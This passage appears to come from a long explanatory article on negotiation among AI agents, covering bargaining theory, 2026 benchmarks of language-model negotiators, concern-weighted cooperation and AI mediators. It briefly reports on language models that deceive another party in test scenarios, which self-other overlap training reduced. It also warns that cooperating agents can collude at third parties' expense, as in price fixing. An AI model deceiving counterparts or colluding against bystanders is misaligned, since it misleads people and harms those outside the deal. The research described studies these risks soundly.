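where d_A and d_B are the two parties' utilities at the disagreement point.

Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree how to split it, and care only about the money. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is highest at $50 each. If A has another offer worth $40, the product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is A's share. It peaks at x = 70, so the other offer raises A's share by $20.

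Nash derived the rule from conditions that a fair solution should satisfy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five:

- Neither party gets less than it would without an agreement.
- No other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the parties are in identical positions, they get the same.
- The units and the zero point of a party's utility make no difference. A party that counts in cents, or includes $10 it already has in the bank, gets the same deal.
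- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen leaves the solution unchanged.

Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies all five, provided the possible outcomes form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convex means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible, which is true if the parties can use lotteries.

The agents don't need a common scale. Doubling all of B's numbers, for example, doubles every product and leaves the order of the deals unchanged. Empathic agents also multiply utilities, but they use the raw numbers instead of the gains over disagreement, so adding a constant to one agent's utilities can change their answer. The two methods agree at the bottleneck because the standstill scores 0.

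The fifth condition is open to dispute. Suppose a new regulation stops B from receiving more than $50 of the $100. The solution remains $50 each, since that split is still available. But $50 is now the most B could get and only half of what A could get, so A might reasonably ask for more.

### Making concessions

In each round of the monotonic concession protocol, two self-interested agents propose deals at the same time. If either finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own, they have an agreement. Otherwise, each can repeat its proposal or make one that is better for the other agent. Neither agent may take back a concession. If both repeat their proposals, the negotiation ends at the disagreement point.

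These rules leave open who should concede and by how much. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested an answer in 1930: the party less willing to risk a breakdown should concede. An agent's willingness to take that risk is

risk_i = (u_i(own offer) − u_i(other's offer)) / u_i(own offer)

with utility measured from the disagreement point. If agent i accepts the other's offer, it gets u_i(other's offer) for certain. If it insists, it gets either u_i(own offer) or nothing. Insisting pays only while the probability of a breakdown is below risk_i. Under the Zeuthen strategy, the agent with the lower value concedes just enough that the other agent's value becomes the lower one.

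Suppose two workshops, A and B, share 12 hours a day on a machine. They divide the time into two-hour blocks, and each must get at least one. Every hour is worth 1 to A. B's first six hours are worth 1 each to B, and any further hours are worth 0.5 each. If they fail to agree, neither can use the machine.

| Round | A's offer (hours for A, B) | B's offer (hours for A, B) | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
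|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2 | 2, 10 | (10 − 2)/10 = 0.80 | (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 | B |
| 2 | 10, 2 | 4, 8 | (10 − 4)/10 = 0.60 | (7 − 2)/7 = 0.71 | A |
| 3 | 8, 4 | 4, 8 | (8 − 4)/8 = 0.50 | (7 − 4)/7 = 0.43 | B |
| 4 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25 | (6 − 4)/6 = 0.33 | A |
| 5 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | | | agreement |

The five possible splits, from A's opening offer to B's, have products of 20, 32, 36, 28 and 16, so the agents have reached the Nash solution, the split with the highest product. Rearranging the two risk formulas shows that A's risk is lower than B's exactly when A's offer has the lower product. The agent whose offer has the lower product therefore always concedes, moving to an offer with a higher product than its opponent's current offer, and the process ends at the highest product available.

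Neither agent gives any weight to the other's outcome, yet no other deal would be better for both than the one they reach. But each agent needs to know the other's utilities, and an agent may have reason to misstate its own. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what counts as a concession, because a new offer may be better for one opponent and worse for another.

### How language-model agents bargain

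Language-model agents don't follow the Zeuthen strategy unless somebody programs them to. They exchange messages and offers, and several studies from 2026 measured how closely their negotiating matches what theory recommends.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which an agent haggles over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The researchers program the simulated party's urgency, style and highest or lowest acceptable price, so they know exactly what the agent could have achieved. As in the monotonic concession protocol, neither side may take back a concession. Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 episodes. In a third of these, no price could suit both sides.

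When a deal was possible, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini nearly always made one. The models differed far more in how much of the surplus (the gap between the two sides' limits) they took. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but took only 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 69%. GPT-4o-mini took 19%, less than a simple program that gave up a fixed fraction of its remaining room in each round. When the two sides' limits left no room for a deal, twelve of the thirteen models never made one.

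Better information often didn't help. All thirteen models got less of the surplus when the simulated party's wording revealed its attitude than when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents the exact probabilities of the other side's possible limits, urgency and style. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible play.

The high deal rate matters more than the surplus figures for designing joint solutions. When two parties haggle over a single price, every price within both their limits is Pareto-optimal, so a tougher agent only takes money from the other side. Researchers need negotiations over more than one issue to test whether agents miss gains that both sides could share.

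*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides one. A seller who makes goods at 30 a unit negotiates with a shop that resells them at 60. They must agree on both a quantity and a total payment, and only the shop knows whether demand is high or low. Economists have worked out an equilibrium for this game, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given what it infers from the other's offers. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with the equilibrium.

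The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the instructions, profits shrank with each round. With that shrinkage included, the agents kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% for the equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the 66% figure as a stress test, since a round between language models takes only seconds.

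In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models also accepted deals that lost money for one side, although their instructions were to reject such deals. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. The weakest models therefore fail Nash's first condition fairly often. A program could catch these deals by checking each one for a loss before anyone signs.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) looks at the channels through which agents would negotiate in practice. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. Both specify how messages travel, but they don't make a negotiation fair or efficient.

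To see what extra rules would add, Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, the total value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields 300, or 75% of the maximum, and leaves both agents worse off.

In free conversation, the deals agents reached had an average value of 75% to 76%, about as good as the even split. Albayaydh and Zhao then required fixed message types for offers and acceptances. All the negotiations ended in agreement, up from well over 90%. The average value rose to 84% for one model but stayed at 76% for the other. Adding a program that checked messages against the rules before delivery raised the second model's average to 78%. The experiment used only two small Llama models with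 30 trials per condition, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest agents. The results do show that agents can exchange orderly messages and reach agreement without reaching a good deal.

The same caution applies to rules that reward honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by bidding below its true value. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one. The right bidder won every time, so the difference was not visible from the results alone.

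### Contracts instead of concern

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test than haggling. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, selfish agents failed to cooperate in it even when they had a model of their partner. If suitable rules can make such agents cooperate, then agents don't need concern for each other even here.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, and were told to maximise their own points. Without further rules, the five newer models almost always chose the selfish option, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

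The researchers then added several kinds of rules. In some games, the same players met repeatedly, while in others they changed partners but could see their new partners' past behaviour. Players could also sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did, or hand their choice to a mediator. The players proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

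A contract can make cooperation the selfish choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version of the game, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the victim 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone betrayer pays the victim 2. Betraying a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a betrayer yields 2 instead of 0. A completely selfish player will therefore cooperate, because cooperating yields 2 and betraying yields 1 whatever the other player does.

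Tewolde and colleagues scored each arrangement from 0%, where everyone is selfish, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation (partners' past actions) | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation (also their past partners' records) | 23% | not tested |
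| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column is the best evidence for this view. Without added rules, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, as the argument about considerate agents predicts. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, selection made cooperation nearly universal. The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do, so greater kindness alone doesn't explain the cooperation.

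However, the models were told to maximise points, so their selfish choices in the plain games were close to following instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would behave if a user asked them to sort something out with a neighbour. Stronger models have also come out since. Comparing the arrangements is more informative than looking at any one model's score, because the models and instructions were the same in every arrangement.

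### Where the rules run out

Agents can negotiate only after somebody has noticed a conflict. In all the 2026 studies described here, the researchers put the agents in a game or negotiation and told them what they could do. Two vehicles that reach a bottleneck at the same moment have to notice the conflict themselves.

An earlier contest came closer to that situation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which was held at the NeurIPS 2024 conference and drew agents from 25 teams. The agents took part in stories about friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers considering a strike, villages forming an alliance and contestants on a reality show. The final stories were new to the agents, which had to work out where cooperation was possible and who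 could be trusted.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in stories that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally. All the entries ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model now long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. But the contest tested whether agents could find the opportunity to cooperate, which a study cannot measure if it explains the game first.

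Both sides also need to accept the rules, and somebody has to enforce them. In CoopEval, the software carried out every contract. Outside the laboratory, a delivery company's agent can refuse to sign. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of arrangement they studied can support cooperation among rational players. They also prove that rejecting every contract and betraying everyone remains an equilibrium. If an agent expects everyone else to refuse, it gains nothing by being the only one willing to sign.

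The choice of rules can cause a conflict of interest, since a rule about who makes the first offer may favour one side. Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave that choice to the companies that design the agents. This is more promising than leaving it to the agents, because a company has a reason to want rules that suit both buyers and sellers if its agents will sometimes buy and sometimes sell, though not if they will only buy.

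Even rules that everyone accepts can favour whoever needs a deal least. A's outside offer of $40 raised A's share of the $100 to $70, and it would have done so even if B had needed the money for medicine. In the standard theory of alternating offers, the more patient side also gets more. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience levels in the instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design could explain. Differences in bargaining skill can also shift the split. A bargaining rule rewards the side that can hold out longer and ignores who would suffer more, which an empathic agent is supposed to consider.

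People outside the negotiation have no bargaining power. Suppose two delivery companies' agents settle a dispute over a main road by sending half the vans down a residential street. The deal is a Pareto improvement for the companies, but the residents lose. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can cooperate at other people's expense, as competing shops do when they fix prices.

A defender of negotiation could reply that the rules can be extended. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain over harms such as noise and smoke as they do over anything else. The residents could have their own agent, with the power to demand payment for every van. The companies' contract could be void without that agent's consent. A public record of how each company treats residents would let customers avoid the worst companies.

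Contracts are the more promising half of this reply. They worked best in CoopEval, but everyone affected by a deal there was also a player who could propose terms and refuse to sign. Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, and giving the models more of their partners' history made the results worse.

A seat for the residents would also reduce the companies' profits, so neither company's agent has a reason to propose one. A city council could require it, but the council would have to care about the residents. The agents can then remain entirely selfish, but only because someone else considered the residents' interests when writing the rules.

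## Third view: make other parties' welfare part of the agent's own goal

In the delivery-van example, the residents needed a council to write rules on their behalf. Supporters of a third view would instead have the delivery companies' agents count the residents' loss when choosing a route. Then nobody has to foresee every street and every kind of harm, and the residents don't need bargaining power.

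This view starts from the fact that an agent's goal determines how it acts on a forecast. An agent may predict exactly how many vans will pass a bedroom window at night and how badly the people inside will sleep, but if their sleep isn't part of its goal, it will send the vans anyway.

### A weight on the other party's outcome

Albarracin and colleagues put the other party into the goal with a single number. Their agents score each action by

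(1 − λ) × own outcome + λ × other party's outcome

where λ is the concern weight, from 0 to 1. The agents come from active inference, a theory of perception and action with its own vocabulary, but in these games the outcomes are simply expected points. (Some agents also get a bonus for learning about their partner.)

The bottleneck example shows how λ can remove a conflict of interest. Going first is worth 1 to either vehicle, while waiting is worth 0.9 to A and 0.8 to B. With the weighted score, A gets 1 − 0.2λ from going first and 0.9 + 0.1λ from waiting, so it prefers to wait once its λ is above 1/3. B would lose more by waiting, and prefers to wait only if its λ is above 2/3. If both weights lie between 1/3 and 2/3, both vehicles want B to go first and there is nothing left to settle. At λ = 1/2 this is true of every encounter, because both agents are then maximising the same thing, half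 the sum of the two outcomes. (They still need a common scale, as in the first view.)

More concern can bring the conflict back. If both weights are above 2/3, A wants B to go first and B wants A to go first, so both may wait at the entrance. In *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017) call pure altruism logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it. At λ = 1, each agent ignores its own wants, which are all the other agent is trying to satisfy.

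### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Albarracin and colleagues test λ in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs used for the first view. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p.

| Agent's choice | Agent's expected points | Partner's expected points |
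|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3p | 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p |
| Betray | 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p | 1 − p |
| Difference made by cooperating | −(1 + p) | 4 − p |

Cooperating costs the agent 1 + p points and gives the partner 4 − p. Weighting the two differences gives

−(1 − λ)(1 + p) + λ(4 − p) = 5λ − p − 1

Cooperating gives the agent a higher score when this is positive, that is, when λ is above (1 + p)/5. The threshold is 0.2 if the partner is certain to betray and 0.4 if the partner is certain to cooperate.

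Oddly, the threshold rises with p, so an agent needs more concern to cooperate with a cooperator than with a betrayer. This is because an agent that helps a betrayer gives up 1 point and gives the partner 4, while one that helps a cooperator gives up 2 and gives the partner 3. An agent with λ = 0.3 therefore prefers to betray partners who cooperate and to cooperate with partners who betray, which is the opposite of what most people would call fair. This matters for whether concern can protect itself.

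### What the simulations found

Albarracin and colleagues had pairs of agents with equal λ play 100 rounds, 20 times for each setting. The agents usually, but not always, chose the option with the higher score, so cooperation rises gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. Some agents updated a model of their partner as they played, including an estimate of the partner's λ, while others used a simpler forecast.

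| λ of both agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation, partner model updated | Rounds of mutual cooperation, simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.50 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Better prediction increased cooperation near the threshold, where agents were already almost willing to cooperate. At λ = 0.6, pairs that updated their partner model cooperated in 95% of rounds. Better prediction made no difference to pairs without concern (λ = 0), which never cooperated. Concern also helped agents recover from mistakes. At λ = 0.7, a stray betrayal disrupted cooperation only briefly, while agents with little concern typically kept betraying each other.

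The result at λ = 0 follows from the algebra. The score for cooperating is then −p − 1, which is negative for every possible p, so no forecast can make cooperation attractive to an agent that considers one round at a time. The simulation confirms only that the model works as designed.

In a second simulation, from *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026), an agent that tries to keep its own energy near a target level has a piece of food and a hungry partner. When the agent could see its partner's energy but its goal didn't depend on that energy, it ate the food. When its goal counted the partner's shortfall as part of its own, it passed the food over, as long as this coupling was strong enough. It stopped helping when its goal used the wrong partner's energy reading. This experiment has the same limitation as the first. As Sanyal acknowledges, switching off the coupling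 removes the only way the partner's need could affect the choice, so the result doesn't show that observation alone is useless in richer systems. The simulation does show that an agent whose goal includes its partner's need can still fail to help when it lacks the energy. When the agent had to fetch the food from the end of a corridor, it rescued its partner if moving and staying alive used little energy. When they used a medium or high amount, no coupling strength that Sanyal tried led to a rescue.

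These results suggest that understanding is sometimes enough, because contracts can make selfish agents cooperate by changing the payoffs. Concern is needed where nobody has changed the payoffs and the other party can't reward or punish the agent later, as with the residents along the vans' route.

### Teaching an agent to care

Before Albarracin and colleagues, several groups had built concern for others into agents that learn by trial and error. They usually started with the example of a robot that harms bystanders because its designer forgot to mention them in its goal. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) use a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They train a second network on a weighted average of estimates of how good the situation is for the robot and how good the robot would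 find it if it swapped places with the other party. Their "selfishness" weight corresponds to 1 − λ.

In their first test, the robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it keeps running, up to 500 steps. Either can injure the other in a collision, and an injured cat leaves the room. A selfish robot benefits from injuring the cat, since the cat is the only danger. Robots with more concern for the cat learned more slowly but injured it less often, and eventually learned to survive without hurting it.

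In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1 point to whoever collects it, and each further one is worth 0.1 less. The division was most equal at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.75, the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

Swapping places works for events that harm nearly everyone, such as falls and collisions. It goes wrong when tastes differ. A robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. Bussmann and colleagues also program the swap by hand and give the robot the cat's location even when the cat is out of sight.

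*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) avoids the swap by giving the agent a list of what others might value, with a probability for each possibility. When the agent finishes its task, it receives its own reward plus a share of the reward others can expect from the state it leaves the world in. It doesn't need to know who will come next. In one example, a factory has a single key that agents can store in only two places, so where one agent leaves it affects everyone who needs it afterwards.

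"Caring coefficients" set how much the others count, and can differ for each party. The designer can also choose what the agent counts. One version considers only the party that would end up worst off. Another penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gives it no credit for improving their position, which suits a robot that should stay out of people's way. However, an agent that expects a penalty for its damage when it finishes may put off finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step carries a penalty and there is always a way to reach the end. Their *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) presents the same idea as a way for an agent to respect people whose values differ.

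### Concern on the road

Research on automated driving has a weight of this kind too, which it borrowed from psychology. Social value orientation describes how much a person cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own. Researchers express it as an angle φ and score an action by

cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × others' outcome

An angle of 0° is pure selfishness, 45° gives equal weight to both sides, and 90° is pure altruism. The angle carries the same information as λ, since tan φ = λ/(1 − λ). A λ of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 34°.

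A vehicle can have an angle of its own, as in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), where the angle makes it yield to pedestrians. It can also estimate a human driver's angle to judge whether that driver will let it merge. Schwarting and colleagues did both in 2019. According to *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023), they showed that a game-theoretic model explains and reproduces human driving better when it includes the drivers' social preferences. That is a good reason for a vehicle to include drivers' concern for others in its forecast, even if it has no such concern itself.

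According to *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), the best angle for the vehicle, judged by traffic as a whole, lies between the two extremes. This fits the bottleneck calculation, where both too little and too much concern cause a conflict. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* also raises a difficulty for any formula that separates "own" from "others'" welfare. Avoiding a crash benefits both drivers, so it isn't clear which side of the sum it belongs on.

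### Learning to judge how others are doing

The most direct successor to the cat experiment is *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026). Earlier agents with social preferences usually read the other agents' rewards directly, which is almost never possible outside a simulation. In this paper, each agent instead learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to what it sees happening to the others. During training, the agents see what the others observe and do, but not how much reward they get.

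In one of the games, five agents are in a locked room. At least three have to pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, so that anyone at the door can leave and earn 10. Selfish learners never pull it, because pulling only benefits somebody else. Agents that valued the others' average outcome reached the best possible total of 17 points. However, it was always the same agents who pulled the lever and lost points.

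In a second game, five agents eat apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In the most productive group, agents could see the others' true rewards and valued their average. This group harvested 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. A group whose agents used their own reward models and disliked inequality harvested about 12% less, but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Valuing the average can therefore leave one party with nothing, so the rule for combining outcomes matters as much as the weight on others' welfare.

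Mohamed and colleagues also made two of the five agents value each apple twice as much as the others did. An agent that judges others by its own rewards misjudges these two, just as the robot misjudges the cat. The groups still cooperated, but none gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when the agents could see the true rewards.

### Making a language model treat others like itself

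A large language model has no explicit parameter λ, so researchers have to estimate its concern for others from its choices or try to change it by training. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) describe one such training method in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They based it on a neuroscience finding that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between the brain's responses to self and other in regions linked to empathy. They run a model on a sentence about itself and a matching sentence about somebody else, measure how much its internal activity differs between the two, and train the model to reduce that difference.

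They then tested whether the models would deceive another party in a short written scenario. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% for Mistral 7B, from 100% to 9.3% for Gemma 27B and from 100% to 2.7% for CalmeRys 78B. These are large effects for about an hour of training, though the models are now old. In a reply to a critic on the forum LessWrong, Vaiana called it early work and did not claim it was better than other methods.

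It is less clear that the training produces concern for others. The test measured deception, and a model can stop deceiving people without giving any weight to their welfare. The method is also in tension with the part of the definition of empathy that requires an agent to distinguish itself from others. A delivery van that represented the ambulance exactly as it represents itself could not tell that the ambulance's journey is more urgent.

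### The exploited agent

The cat moved at random and the others in the factory followed fixed habits, so neither could learn to take advantage of a considerate agent. Albarracin and colleagues paired considerate agents with selfish ones that could choose to betray them, and the result is the main objection to this view.

An agent at λ = 0.6 facing one at λ = 0 cooperated in every round while its partner betrayed it, so it got 0 points per round and its partner got 5. Its forecasts were almost perfect against a partner that always betrays, but it cooperated anyway because giving the betrayer 5 points is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to it, while betraying back would be worth only 1.

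The agent arguably achieved its goal, since the two players together earned 5 points per round, compared with 2 if both had betrayed. But the agent's points belong to its principal, who would soon want a tougher agent, as the second view predicts. Its generosity also rewards selfishness, because a selfish agent earns 5 points per round against a considerate opponent, while a second considerate agent would earn only about 3.

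### Concern that depends on the partner

The natural solution is to make concern conditional. An agent could start at λ = 0.6 and drop to 0 when a partner keeps betraying it. Dropping to 0 after three betrayals would leave it 15 points behind over 100 rounds instead of 500. Albarracin and colleagues propose adjusting λ this way but have not tested it. Their agents estimate how much the partner cares but don't use the estimate to change their own λ. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) comes closer to conditional concern, since its agents use perspective-taking to decide how much of their reward to give away.

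A fixed weight would be simpler, if a moderate λ could make an agent cooperate with cooperators and betray betrayers. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, use the same weighted sum to work out when this is possible. An agent keeps cooperating with a cooperator if λ is above one threshold, and betrays a betrayer if λ is below another. With the usual payoffs, those thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, so no λ meets both conditions. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.5, the first threshold falls to 0.1, and any λ between 0.1 and 0.2 makes an agent return both cooperation and betrayal.

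Salahshour and Couzin also let such agents evolve. In a simulated population of 10,000, each agent inherited a weight, played according to it, and had more offspring the more points it actually earned. With a reward of 3, selfish agents took over. Cooperation evolved only when the reward was above 4, and even then it came and went. Agents that answered betrayal with betrayal kept selfish agents from spreading, but unconditional cooperators then displaced them, which allowed selfish agents to spread again. All of this assumes that each agent knows how much its opponent cares.

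Real agents have to guess how altruistic others are. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that cooperation then depends more on what players believe about each other than on how altruistic they are. When the fear of being betrayed outweighs the temptation to betray, one group can cooperate fully and another not at all, even if both have the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is. With the other payoffs as above, that condition again holds when the reward is above 4. Doubt can also undo cooperation that correct beliefs would support, so two agents with conditional concern might each wait for proof that the other cares.

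Accidental betrayals cause a related problem. Agents with a fixed λ of 0.7 recover from one because they go on caring about each other. If both agents instead drop to λ = 0 at the first betrayal, a single accident can end their cooperation for good. An agent with conditional concern therefore has to tolerate some betrayal, and a clever opponent can learn exactly how much it tolerates.

Albarracin and colleagues tested one partner that responds to how it is treated: tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Against it, an agent at λ = 0.3 that considered only the current round cooperated 47.0% of the time. This is roughly what the threshold implies, since such an agent prefers to cooperate only while it thinks the partner will probably betray. When the agent planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated 94.7% of the time, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93 points per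 round.

Planning ahead didn't help in general. When one of two agents at λ = 0.4 planned three rounds ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 52.9% to 46.1%. The other agent's behaviour depended little on what the planner had just done, so the planner gained almost nothing later by cooperating now.

The tit-for-tat result is better evidence of reciprocity than of concern. By cooperating, the agent loses at most 2 points in the current round. In the next round, it gains at least 3 points from facing a cooperator instead of a betrayer. A completely selfish agent that planned two rounds ahead and understood tit-for-tat would therefore also have a reason to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain part of the effect they attribute to λ.

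An agent that cares only about those who care back has no concern for parties that cannot return a favour, such as the cat or residents who don't know which company sent the vans. Yet these are the parties this view had the most to offer. Separate weights for each party, as in *Be Considerate*, offer a way round this. A delivery agent could keep a fixed weight for the residents, who have no way to exploit it, and cut its weight for a rival company that breaks its promises.

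## Fourth view: let a neutral party find the agreement

An agent that adjusts its concern for each party still has to find out what the parties want, and rivals have good reason not to say. Suppose two delivery companies need the same loading bay. One must unload in the morning, while the other could easily wait until the afternoon. Neither tells the other, because the flexible company might be asked to move for nothing and the hurried one might be charged for the morning slot. If both confided in a neutral party, that party could propose that the hurried company use the bay in the morning and the flexible one in the afternoon.

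The best argument for a mediator is that two sides negotiating directly each hold back information that a good compromise needs. Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that both sides share the gains from frankness, but only the side that speaks frankly risks being exploited. With a mediator, the companies' agents don't have to run the same program or care about each other, but they do have to trust the mediator with their secrets.

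Negotiators face other obstacles besides secrecy. Yang and Nyarko cite a review of 32 studies in which both sides sometimes wanted the same outcome on an issue, yet one in five agreements didn't include it. People also judge terms more favourably when they come from a neutral party than from an opponent.

### Improving a deal after the handshake

In *Post-settlement settlements* (1985), Howard Raiffa, a Harvard mathematician who worked on negotiation, named one way to make frankness safer. The parties first negotiate an ordinary deal by themselves. A neutral helper then talks to each of them in private and proposes a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept it. Otherwise, the first deal stands.

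Albayaydh and Zhao's two agents could have benefited from such a helper. Each agent valued the good it preferred at 2 per unit and the other good at 1 per unit, so an even split of the 100 units of each good was worth 150 to each agent. A helper who knew each agent's preferences could have proposed a trade worth 200 to each.

A mediator who starts without a deal wants to know the least each side would accept, but people are reluctant to reveal that. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003), Raiffa notes that a post-settlement helper, who tries to improve a deal already made, doesn't need to ask, because the first deal replaces those limits. In Nash's bargaining solution, the first deal becomes the disagreement point.

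The first deal also makes it safer to reveal private information. Yang and Nyarko describe a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. Until the two sides agree on a price, a seller who learned of the deadline could hold out for more. After that, the seller can't raise the price without the buyer's consent, so the buyer can mention the deadline. The seller may then admit to wanting a quick sale as well.

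An auction experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred for a project, and it was also the cheapest for them to serve. Revealing this before the auction could drive down the price, while the winner could reveal it afterwards and keep the savings. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended the location, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

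The protection is incomplete because the parties still have to divide any gain from the second deal. Suppose a quick transfer is worth $500 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. A seller who knew both figures might refuse any new deal that didn't include another $400. The buyer would be no worse off than under the first deal but would get at most $100 of the $450 gain, so the helper has to keep the $500 figure confidential even after the first deal.

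Early computer versions of the procedure improved few deals. In a 1997 study, 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached the post-settlement stage, and three improved on it. In a 2016 study of a system called Inspire, 21 of 163 such pairs did. Yang and Nyarko blame the design, because the programs relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, which often changed along the way, and because people had to reopen an uncomfortable negotiation to get the improvement.

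### Three minutes with a confidential mediator

A language model can ask people what they want now and write the new deal itself. Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. They chatted by text and could make binding offers that set a price and any other terms. Everyone received $3, plus up to $3 more for a good final agreement. Yang and Nyarko stressed in the instructions that partners were not competing for this bonus.

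Control pairs kept the deal they reached. In the other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the deal, the chat transcript, and as much of the person's confidential instructions as they chose to paste in. It then used both interviews to write a replacement deal, which needed both people's consent.

Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. The 319 people who reached a deal and completed the survey rated five statements from 1 to 7:

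| Statement | Control | With mediator | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 (0.38 to 1.11) |
| The agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 (0.32 to 1.10) |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 (0.28 to 1.01) |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| The agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 (−0.23 to 0.31) |

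The mediator lowered the price in two of the 75 proposals and left it unchanged in the rest, but it added other terms. Seventy proposals specified when and how to pay, and 65 specified who would handle the transfer or cover the fees. Only 12 of these pairs had included any term besides the price in their own deals.

People in the mediated pairs knew beforehand that an AI system would try to improve their deal, but the figures don't suggest that they saved details for later because of this. Of the deals they made on their own, 16% had extra terms, compared with 10% in the control group.

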